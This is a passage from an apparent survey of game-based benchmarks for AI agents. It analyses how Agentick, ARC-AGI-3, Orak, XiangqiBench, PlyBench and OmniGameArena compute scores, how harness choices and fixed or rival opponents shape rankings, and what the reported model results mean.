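| Mean success rate | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 |
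| PPO after 500,000 steps | 0.441 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| PPO after 2 million steps | 0.679 | 0.339 | 0.239 | 0.209 |

All three rows fall from left to right, so on average the difficulty labels are in the intended order. Success drops by 0.214 between easy and medium but by only 0.042 between hard and expert. The last drop is small partly because scores on some tasks can't fall much further. If every model already fails the lights puzzle at the hard level, the expert level can't lower its score.

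An average can also hide individual tasks whose difficulty levels are out of order. The developers have PPO training curves at all four levels for 21 tasks, and four of these do not follow the order from easy to expert. The PPO rows are also weaker evidence for the gap between levels than the first row, because their easy column covers all 37 tasks and their expert column only 21.

The four levels count equally in the overall score, but agents succeed mostly at the lower ones. Easy and medium tasks account for 69% of the summed success rates in the first row. Two agents that differ mainly on expert tasks will therefore have similar overall scores.

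### Equal weight for categories

The overall score in the results table is the plain average of the six category scores. For the leader:

(0.568 + 0.557 + 0.445 + 0.413 + 0.350 + 0.348) / 6 = 0.447

Each category counts for a sixth of the total, however many tasks it contains. Each of the three generalisation tasks therefore counts for 1/18 of the total and each of the nine planning tasks for 1/54, so one generalisation task counts as much as three planning tasks.

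The alternative is to count every task equally, which means multiplying each category score by its number of tasks and dividing the sum by 37. For the leader this gives 17.559 / 37, or about 0.475. The same calculation for the other agents produces these totals:

| Agent | Equal weight by category | Equal weight by task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 250,000 examples | 0.447 | 0.475 |
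| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 120,000 examples | 0.354 | 0.373 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.309 | 0.301 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.287 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| PPO, 500,000 steps | 0.226 | 0.231 |

The top of the ranking stays the same, but GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO shrinks from 0.022 to 0.006, and the last two agents swap places. This is because weighting categories equally favours language models over PPO. Language models are relatively strong on generalisation, which has the fewest tasks and so gains the most weight, while PPO is relatively strong on planning, which has the most tasks and loses the most weight.

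Weighting the categories equally keeps the total score from depending on how many planning tasks the developers wrote. But it also lets three tasks determine a sixth of that score, even though they supply only 300 episodes and planning supplies 900.

Agentick's leaderboard rules define the overall score differently again, as the average over all pairs of task and level, which gives every task equal weight. Scores under these rules are not directly comparable with the published totals. The leader's published total of 0.447 would be about 0.475 under the leaderboard's weighting, before any effect from limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1. A new entry with a leaderboard score of 0.460 could therefore appear to beat the leader while actually trailing it.

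## ARC-AGI-3: solo games scored against human players

ARC-AGI-3, a suite of solo games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, sets its top score by human play. An agent gets full marks if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than a typical successful human tester needed on a first try. Agentick instead scores every task against a program, so someone must first write a good one for each task.

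The Foundation's two earlier suites consisted of static puzzles. A player studied a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. The technical report for the new suite, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the Foundation moved to games because a static puzzle presents all its information at once, whereas a game can test whether an agent looks for information and works out for itself what to aim for.

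### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so response time doesn't matter. The agent is told which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. It has to infer the rules and the likely goal by trying actions and seeing what changes, then plan a way to reach that goal.

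The designers tried to keep models from relying on knowledge from their training data. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided resemblance to existing games. The games' titles are four-character codes such as ls20 and ft09, since a descriptive name could give away the goal. BALROG took nearly the opposite approach by using well-known games.

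The suite has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak to the companies. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, only for its prize competition. According to *Schema* (2026), the public games contain 183 levels, six to ten per game. The hidden games have at least six levels each.

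The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so public and semi-private scores are not directly comparable. The official leaderboard lists only semi-private scores. The Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

### Rising difficulty and repeated attempts

Each ARC-AGI-3 game gets harder as it goes on, whereas Agentick has separate easy and hard settings. The first level is a tutorial that a player may stumble through while finding out what the keys do. Random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries, but for levels in general the designers wanted it to succeed no more than once in 10,000. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, and the designers avoided games that only repeat one idea on a bigger board. Levels also tend to get longer. In vc33, the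 first takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50.

According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent plays each game through once. It can restart the current level after a defeat. It can also restart the level at any time, which uses one action. It can't return to a finished level or restart the whole game.

Agents can attempt a level any number of times within a limit on actions. On the official leaderboard, a run ends when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, including those from failed attempts. Like the agents, the human testers had one playthrough and could restart the current level.

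### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how it is calculated. Only actions that reach the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

For each level that the agent finishes, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took:

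level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that matches the human baseline scores 1, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, because the score squares the ratio of human to agent actions. The Foundation chose the square to penalize trial and error more heavily than a plain ratio would. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text and the scoring page both limit a level to 1.15.

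The levels of a game then count in proportion to their number, so level 6 weighs six times as much as level 1. If a game has n levels and the agent finishes the first k:

game score = the smaller of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + k × Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here S₁ is the score on level 1, and so on. The first fraction is a ceiling that depends only on how many levels the agent finished. The total is the plain average of the game scores, so every game counts equally, however many levels it has.

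Suppose a game has six levels and the agent gets stuck on the last one. The action counts are invented:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 4 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
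| 6 | 60 | Stopped at 300 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 21 | 10.38 |

The game score is 10.38 / 21, or 49.4%. This is below the ceiling for five levels out of six, which is 15 / 21, or 71.4%. The ceiling would lower the score of an agent that was very fast on all five levels, since five scores of 1.15 would otherwise give 82.1%. Taking twice as many actions as the human lowered the game score by 3.6 percentage points on level 1 and 17.9 points on level 5.

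### Where the human numbers come from

The Foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for most games, and paid them a fixed fee plus five dollars for each game they solved. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by number of actions and uses the upper median as the human baseline, which is third place among four or five finishers. This baseline is much more reliable than SmartPlay's, which came from three players who already knew the games.

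ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the baseline is a median. The baseline was originally the second-best tester's result, and level scores were capped at 1.00. But in one game, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. The cap also meant that a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap to 1.15, which increased scores by about half a percentage point.

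The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. In the public set, players solved the whole game in 145 of the 342 recorded plays (42%). The rate ranges from 10 out of 10 in r11l to 2 out of 14 in bp35.

These rates affect the baseline because only people who finish a level enter its ranking. In bp35, only two people are ranked on the last level, and the baseline is the slower of their two results. The baseline for late levels therefore reflects a typical successful player, and a score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%, based on the Foundation's gameplay logs.

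### From under 1% to 100%

No model reached 1% at launch. The Decoder put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, while the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. ARC Prize later scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and OpenAI wanted to know why a model that had helped settle open problems in mathematics did so poorly at puzzle games.

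The harness was part of the answer. The Foundation's Standard harness sends the model its earlier observations and visible replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. Once this history passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold at most about 40 grids, and an agent on a long level may no longer have a record of how the level began. The model can write notes to itself because, according to the prompt, its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

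OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and turned on compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary when the history gets too long. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The 38.3% can't be compared with the official 7.8% because it comes from the public games.

By September the Foundation was reporting results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 3, gives scores on the semi-private games for several levels of reasoning effort:

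| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Effort makes little difference with the adapter, but with the Standard harness, going from medium to max effort adds 24 points and cuts the cost nearly in half, because a model that reasons more takes fewer actions and so makes fewer calls. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

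GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on November 18. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fuller results that the Foundation released on December 4. Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

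### The dispute over harnesses

The Foundation and OpenAI disagree about which of these numbers measures the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% in its opening summary and declared the benchmark saturated. Three days after the Foundation published its results, Constantin (2026) took the opposite view in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, which stressed the 62.7%.

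The Foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and it argues for a single plain harness on that basis. People arrive at the testing centre with no special preparation, so the Foundation thinks models should have none either. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, so any difference in score comes from the models.

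The Foundation also had evidence that results from special harnesses can be misleading. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from a Duke University team raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses include their designers' knowledge of particular games, and it lists them separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has three self-reported entries between 99% and 100% on the public games, one of which cost only $400.

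OpenAI argues that the Standard harness doesn't isolate the model either, because two of its design choices take away something the model normally has. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning over a long conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation outgrows its limit. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also work this way. Under the Standard harness, the model had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. On this view, a test of how the system will perform in use should run it the way people use it.

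The Foundation's evidence from the Duke harness doesn't rebut this argument, because people who had seen some of the games built that harness. But keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old turns are general settings that contain no information about any game. The Foundation had also predicted that good general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the makers' own products.

The adapter alone doesn't explain Astra's score, though the headline suggested it did. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, and it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones, so most of the difference must come from the model.

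### What the two harnesses do differently

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, took the gap apart for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. He ran four public games in four versions of the Foundation's harness, changing roughly one feature at a time:

| Version | Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
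| Summaries with notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries without notes | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap without any access to private reasoning. If this holds more widely, the Foundation could keep one harness for everyone and still remove most of the handicap, because any model can write a summary. The result is tentative because Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap and counted one run for each combination. The Standard harness scored 58 on ft09 in one run and 18 in another. He also replaced one run of the version without notes after seeing its result. With the original run, that version's mean rises to 49.7.

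A separate experiment of his suggests why memory matters so much here. He built short artificial tasks in which a model needs a fact from many turns earlier, and he cut off the old turns. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, and in 15 of 200, about the rate of guessing, when it could not. Much of what an agent learns in an ARC game cannot be looked up again. The agent works out rules by experiment, and it can recover a lost rule only by taking more actions, which lowers its score.

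The loss is also larger in late levels, which carry the most weight, so an agent that forgets scores far lower than its early play would suggest. In the Foundation's published runs on all 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached with the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the adapter. From level 4 on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the adapter. It won nine games outright with the adapter and none with the Standard harness.

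Even with the adapter, the games that are hard for Gemini 3.8 Flash differ from those that are hard for people. All ten testers solved r11l, but the model scored 14.29, the maximum for completing two of its six levels. Only four of ten testers solved ft09, on which the model scored 100.

Each company's adapter uses its own format and passes along reasoning that outsiders can't read, so a comparison between two adapter scores is partly a comparison of the companies' software. Adapter scores also no longer separate the best models by much. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart with adapters and 20.5 points apart on the Standard harness. The Standard harness still ranks the leaders, but its scores partly reflect how well each model plays without its memory.

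Systems built specifically for the suite have done better on hidden games than the Foundation's early tests suggested. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 prize competition, which uses the fully private games, with a score of 72.56%. Entrants had to run open models offline. Their preparation carried over to games they had never seen, but a $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

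## Orak and XiangqiBench: fixed opponents and rival models

ARC-AGI-3 has no opponents, and the opponents in Agentick follow short scripts. Games such as StarCraft II and Chinese chess allow much stronger opponents, which can be either a fixed program that every agent faces or other language models. Orak, a suite from 2025, used both kinds of opponent for StarCraft II, and the models ranked differently against each. Two benchmarks from 2026, XiangqiBench and PlyBench, use only fixed opponents, which makes it easier to see what playing against them measures.

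### Orak's twelve games

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve popular video games, two from each of six genres, and scores each separately out of 100. The table includes both the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, and the average of three human novices.

| Game (genre) | What the score measures | Runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III (action) | 10 points for each of ten stages cleared | 5 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
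| Super Mario (action) | Share of the distance to the flag | 20 | 38.0 | 100.0 |
| Ace Attorney (adventure) | Correct answers in court (70%) and speed (30%) | 3 | 55.7 | 87.8 |
| Her Story (adventure) | Share of 271 video clips viewed | 3 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Pokémon Red (role-playing) | Share of 12 story milestones reached | 3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Darkest Dungeon (role-playing) | Fights won, heroes alive and low stress | 3 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
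| Minecraft (simulation) | Share of attempts that produced the target item | 3 for each of 8 items | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Stardew Valley (simulation) | Farm profit relative to a human expert's | 3 | 59.2 | 69.8 |
| StarCraft II (strategy) | Share of matches won against a built-in bot | 4 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Slay the Spire (strategy) | Floors climbed, plus a bonus for each boss | 3 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Baba Is You (puzzle) | Progress on the first level | 3 | 73.3 | 100.0 |
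| 2048 (puzzle) | Game points, with 20,000 as the maximum | 5 | 5.1 | 22.7 |

As in SmartPlay, a score of 0 does not represent random play. Random moves scored 5.5 in the game 2048, so Gemini's 5.1 is no better than random play.

Park and colleagues rank the 15 models in each of the twelve games, then order them overall by average rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average rank of 3.5, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, tied at 3.6, and o3-mini at 4.0. Average ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores were. The average scores were 59.7 for Gemini, 57.8 for GPT-5 and 53.9 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 and GPT-4o are no longer tied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose average rank was 5.1, also moves just ahead of o3-mini, 49.4 to 48.7, mostly because it scored 63.9 in Pokémon Red and o3-mini scored 0.

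A model's average rank also depends on which other models were tested. If a new model finishes between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in a few games, the gap between their average ranks changes even though neither has played again. Ranking therefore makes even the results of Orak's solo games relative.

There are too few runs to separate the leaders. GPT-4o's score of 23.6 in Slay the Spire comes from three runs and has a 95% confidence interval of ±54.9 points, compared with ±6.7 points in Super Mario, which had 20 runs. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because Park and colleagues gave every model the prompting method that had worked best for GPT-4o in each game.

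### StarCraft II against a bot and against other models

In StarCraft II, each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units. Park and colleagues first had each model play four matches as Protoss against the game's built-in bot, which played as Zerg at the Hard setting. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all four. Claude won two, and Minitron-8B, a small open model, won none.

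Seven of the models, excluding Gemini, then played each other once as Protoss, for a total of 21 matches, six per model. Claude had the highest Elo rating. Minitron-8B beat GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini and came second, in a group with GPT-4o.

Chance is the simplest explanation and could account for much of the difference. If a model wins two of four matches, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 15% to 85%. A model with a true win rate of 75% against the bot would still win two or fewer of its four matches about 26% of the time. Claude may therefore be as good against the bot as its rating suggests. The arena results also rest on few matches. A model with a 25% chance of winning each match would win at least three of six about 17% of the time. Even among seven equally strong models, one could rank first by chance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that playing each match once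 may have biased the ranking.

Results from Street Fighter III make it less likely that chance alone explains Minitron's result in StarCraft II. Park and colleagues tested models on Street Fighter III both solo and against each other, with eight models playing three games per pair, or 84 games in all. Minitron-8B again had the highest rating, although four models had beaten its solo score of 23.3. The solo scores are noisy, so this reversal is weaker than the one in StarCraft II, but it is based on four times as many games between models.

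Minitron may therefore play in a way that works against language models but fails against the bot. The StarCraft bot follows a timing attack, a plan to strike when its army is relatively strongest. A model that defends badly would lose to it, yet could do well against another model that seldom attacks. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that a second intelligent agent changes the game, but they did not test this. The opponent's race also differs between the bot matches and the arena, so the change in ranking may partly reflect which models handle Zerg better.

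Park and colleagues also scored the arena differently, calculating ratings from the difference between the two armies at the end of each match, with each unit weighted by its cost. A lopsided win can then count for more than a narrow one, whereas the win rate against the bot treats them the same. The paper does not explain how these margins enter a formula designed for the probability of winning.

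Elo's dependence on the pool explains less. Gemini had beaten the bot four times out of four, and its absence may have left first place open for Claude. But no choice of pool can explain why Minitron beat GPT-4o, since that was a match result. Leaving the bot out of the pool also hides a possible non-transitive result, in which GPT-4o won every match against the bot, the bot won every match against Minitron, and Minitron beat GPT-4o. If the bot had been in the pool, no set of ratings could have predicted all three results. However, Minitron beat GPT-4o in a single match, and more matches might well break the cycle.

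The small number of matches is the best-supported explanation for Claude's results, but Minitron's results in two games might reflect a real difference in style. Dozens of matches per pair, with a Protoss bot among the players, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### XiangqiBench: finishing a won game

A weak result against a fixed opponent can mean that the agent played badly or that the opponent was too strong. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) removes much of this ambiguity by starting from positions that the agent should win. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, released in October 2026, has 119 endgames in Chinese chess (xiangqi), nearly all from one classical collection. In each, the agent plays Red and can force checkmate. Chai and colleagues confirmed this with Pikafish, a strong xiangqi engine, or with a search that considers only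 checking moves, and then reviewed every position by hand.

The shortest mates found by the search take 3 to 11 plies, where a ply is one move by one side. The median is nine plies, which requires five correct moves from Red. Pikafish defends at a fixed search depth of 18 plies, and the agent has 40 plies to win. The agent gets no credit for matching the engine's preferred moves.

Twelve models played each of the 119 positions three times under each of two conditions, for a total of 8,568 recorded games. In the "Sighted" condition, the harness sends the agent the board and the legal moves after every ply, and the agent can try out a line of moves on a copy of the board. In the "Restricted" condition, the agent sees the board only once and has no copy. The table gives the five models with the most Sighted wins.

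| Model | Sighted games won (of 357) | Positions won at least once (of 119) | Positions won all three times | Restricted games won (of 357) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 46 | 7 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 21 | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 22 | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The other seven models won 16 Sighted games between them. These results may date quickly, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores after GPT-5.5 suggests.

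### The right first move and the win

In 26.1% of the Sighted games, the agent opened with the move that the search had stored as best, compared with 3.3% expected from picking legal moves at random. The agents rarely won without this move, which began 155 of their 178 Sighted wins. But they won only 13.9% of the 1,117 games in which they opened with it.

A puzzle test that graded only the first move would have ranked the models differently. Gemini and GPT-5.5 found the stored move at nearly equal rates, in 45.1% and 42.9% of games, but Gemini won 22.1% of its games and GPT-5.5 only 9.0%.

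In one position, Red can force mate in five plies with a horse move, a rook sacrifice and a cannon move. Qwen 3.7 Max calculated the whole line before its first move and then played it. DeepSeek V4 Pro began with the same horse move but followed it with a different rook move, which it misidentified as check, and Black checkmated Red on the next move.

Longer mates give an agent more chances to make such a mistake. Across the twelve models, the Sighted success rate was 11.1% for five-ply mates, 6.1% for seven, 2.9% for nine and 1.8% for eleven, roughly halving with each additional Red move. An agent that finds the right move 70% of the time would complete 34% of three-move mates (0.7³) but only 17% of five-move mates (0.7⁵). Real errors are less evenly spread, because a model's wins concentrate on particular positions.

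Agents often overlooked the opponent's plans as well. In 81 positions, Black threatens mate on its next move. In 23.8% of the Sighted games from these positions, the agent's first move ignored the threat and Black mated immediately.

Trying out a line on the copied board gives limited protection, because the agent has to supply Black's replies as well as its own moves. Chai and colleagues found 1,677 cases in which an agent checked a legal line and then played the line's first move. In 49.3% of them, the engine's reply differed from the one the agent had assumed. The assumed reply may sometimes have been just as good, but the agent had still planned for a different continuation. The tool was useful nonetheless, since removing it lowered the success rate from 39.7% to 25.4% on 21 positions that GPT-5.5 had already won at least once.

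Much of the drop from the Sighted to the Restricted condition came from the harness's instructions rather than from having to remember the board. The Restricted prompt described the standard opening position, although the games began from endgames. Of the illegal first moves in that condition, 70.5% would have been legal only in the standard opening. Chai and colleagues later gave both versions the same prompt and tested Gemini on positions it had solved before. It won 48.3% of games with the board updates and tools and 41.7% without them.

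### PlyBench: grading every move

In very small games, a program can calculate perfect play and grade each move as well as the result. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) introduces PlyBench, which does this for tic-tac-toe and for Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. PlyBench finds the best moves in each position with Minimax, an algorithm that searches every continuation to the end of the game, and counts any of those moves as optimal.

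Grading moves is especially useful here because results against a perfect opponent are of little use for measuring an agent's skill. In tic-tac-toe, even an excellent agent can only draw against such an opponent. In the Nim setup that Rada and Lisý use, with piles of one, three, five and seven, the first player always loses to a perfect opponent. All opening moves are therefore equally bad, and the agent's choice among them doesn't measure its skill. Rada and Lisý leave out every position in which all moves are equally good.

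Each model played 100 games against the Minimax program, moving first in half of them. In tic-tac-toe, the smaller models chose an optimal move 88.0% (GPT-5 nano) to 99.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. GPT-5 mini's rate of 92.2% gives it about a 78% chance of making no mistake in a game with three graded moves. The frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2) played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

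Because the correct moves are known, Rada and Lisý could also disguise a game without changing its difficulty for a perfect player. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and win by holding three that add up to 15, which is equivalent to playing on a magic square. Another version adds 5 to every number. On that version, GPT-5 nano fell to 78.5% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B to 77.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 99.1%, higher than on the ordinary board. Scores mostly held up, which suggests the models don't rely only on memorised tic-tac-toe positions.

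Connect Four is too large for easy exact grading, so Rada and Lisý used two weaker fixed opponents. One moves at random, and the other uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates how good a move is by playing out thousands of games from it. Each of the three frontier models won all 10 games against the random player and none of 10 against the MCTS program.

### What a fixed opponent offers and costs

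Like Agentick's scores, XiangqiBench's success rates do not depend on which other models were tested. Every position is winnable, so a model could in principle score 100%. Pikafish searches to a fixed depth rather than for a fixed time, so a faster computer doesn't make it a stronger defender.

The main weakness is saturation. The Connect Four results place all three models between random play and the MCTS program but do not show which is best. The number of moves each model survived against MCTS gives some indication, with 13.9 for Gemini, 10.9 for GPT-5.4 and 6.2 for GLM-5.2. The 95% confidence intervals separate Gemini from GLM-5.2, but GPT-5.4's overlaps both. XiangqiBench has a similar problem with its weakest models, as seven of the twelve won less than 1% of their Sighted games.

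Under the Elo formula, win rates near 0% or 100% reveal little about differences in strength. If one agent has the same rating as the fixed opponent and another is rated 200 points higher, their expected scores are 50% and 76%, and a modest number of games is enough to tell them apart. If the opponent were 800 points weaker, the same two agents would be expected to score 99.0% and 99.7%.

The rules of a match can lead to all wins or all losses as easily as the opponent's strength can. Orak normally pauses StarCraft II while a model thinks. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every match against the Easy bot with the pause, but lost every match against the Hard bot without it, because they averaged between 20 and 99 seconds per decision.

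An agent can also succeed by finding a weakness peculiar to one opponent. In XiangqiBench, Pikafish could not load two of the positions, so a much simpler program defended them. The agents won 39 of their 72 Sighted games on those two positions, or 54%, compared with 3.3% on the other 117. When its other criteria were tied, the simple program favoured moves that gave check. Under the benchmark's version of the rule against endless checking, a side that keeps giving check until the position repeats three times loses. Across both conditions, the agents won 18 games on one position because the program broke this rule.

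Training can make this problem worse. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the very small Llama-3.2-1B on games played by stronger models, including their fights against Street Fighter III's bots. With a character that was not in the training data, its score rose from 0 to 42.0, while GPT-4o scored 10.0 with the same character. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the correct format. The fine-tuned model did not play other models, so it is unclear whether it became better at fighting in general or only at beating these bots.

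Rival models reduce both problems because they play in different styles and get stronger as the field does. But the results are then relative to the other models, and every new agent must play many of them. Such a ranking can be unreliable when each pair meets only once, as in Orak's 21 StarCraft matches.

A series of increasingly strong fixed opponents is a partial remedy that keeps the absolute scale. Street Fighter III's solo mode works this way, with stronger bots at each of its ten stages. None of the 15 models in Orak's main ranking averaged more than 3.3 stages, and the fine-tuned Llama averaged 4.2, so the mode can still measure much better players. PlyBench's Connect Four test would need an opponent stronger than the random player but weaker than the current MCTS program. Rada and Lisý could create one by having the MCTS program simulate fewer games before each move.

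## OmniGameArena: solo, versus and cooperative games on one progress scale

Orak measured its StarCraft II matches with both a win rate against the bot and a rating among the models. In June 2026, *OmniGameArena*, by Lin, Qian and colleagues, introduced a single progress score from 0 to 1 for solo, versus and cooperative games. The scale works well for solo games and reasonably well for cooperative ones. But in versus games, the loser of one match can score higher than the winner of another, and the paper reports those results as win rates instead.

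### Twelve new games

Lin and colleagues built twelve real-time games from scratch in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Seven are solo games. In LastStand, for example, the agent has to stay alive as long as it can on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away. Three are contests between two agents (SkyDuel, CrystalGuard and MidlineClash). The other two, SharedFloor and HandoffRun, are cooperative games in which two copies of the same model play as partners.

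The developers graded each game from 0 to 3 on seven abilities, including reaction, memory, planning and cooperation. A solo game can therefore get a 0 for cooperation, whereas the lowest grade in SmartPlay was 1.

OmniGameArena tested twelve agents: eight commercial models, two open Qwen3.5 models, and two networks trained specifically to play video games. The language models look at the screen and reply with short sequences of key presses and mouse movements. Each agent played five episodes of each game it entered. In the contests, each pair of agents played five matches in each seating order.

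### Three formulas

Each game has its own measure of progress. One example of each kind shows how they differ:

- **Solo (ObstacleRun2D):** score = distance covered / length of the course
- **Versus (CrystalGuard):** score = health left in the agent's own core / the core's full health
- **Cooperative (SharedFloor):** score = value of the orders the team delivered / a fixed maximum

The obstacle course is the simplest case, since an agent that gets 60% of the way scores 0.6 regardless of which other agents take the test. The score has the same weakness as other normalised scores, which is that the designers choose what counts as 1. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The World Won't Wait* about their own suite, RealtimeBench, where a full score means 85 pieces of food in Snake or 25 pipes in a flapping-bird game. They write that normalisation provides "a shared scale, not equal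 difficulty".

The same caution applies to OmniGameArena's solo average. The best score in the game CueChase was 0.840 and the runner-up's was 0.580, a gap of 0.26 that adds 0.037 to a seven-game average. The best score in SoloCraft, where agents complete tasks against a deadline, was only 0.252, which adds 0.036. The winner's lead in CueChase therefore affects the average about as much as the entire top score in SoloCraft.

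In SharedFloor, two players work in a factory, where they pick up parts, upgrade some at a workbench and deliver them to a counter. A basic order is worth one point and an upgraded order two. The published scores are consistent with a maximum of 50 points, so a team that delivers twelve basic and three upgraded orders would score 18 / 50 = 0.36. The score depends on both players, which are always copies of the same model, so adding another model to the test cannot change it. It does not measure how well a model would work with a different partner.

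### Health left as a measure of a contest

CrystalGuard's formula resembles the others, but its result depends on the opponent. If neither side attacks, both cores keep full health and both agents get the maximum score of 1, even though neither won.

The following matches, with invented numbers, show what else can happen. They assume that the agent with the healthier core wins.

| Match | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Winner |
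|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nobody |
| Both attack well | 0.10 | 0.00 | A |
| Both attack badly | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |

Agent B scores eight times as much for losing the third match as agent A does for winning the second. An agent's average would also rise if Lin and colleagues added more agents that seldom attack, much as Elo ratings depend on the pool of players. CrystalGuard has no fixed enemy like the scripted ones in Agentick's chases.

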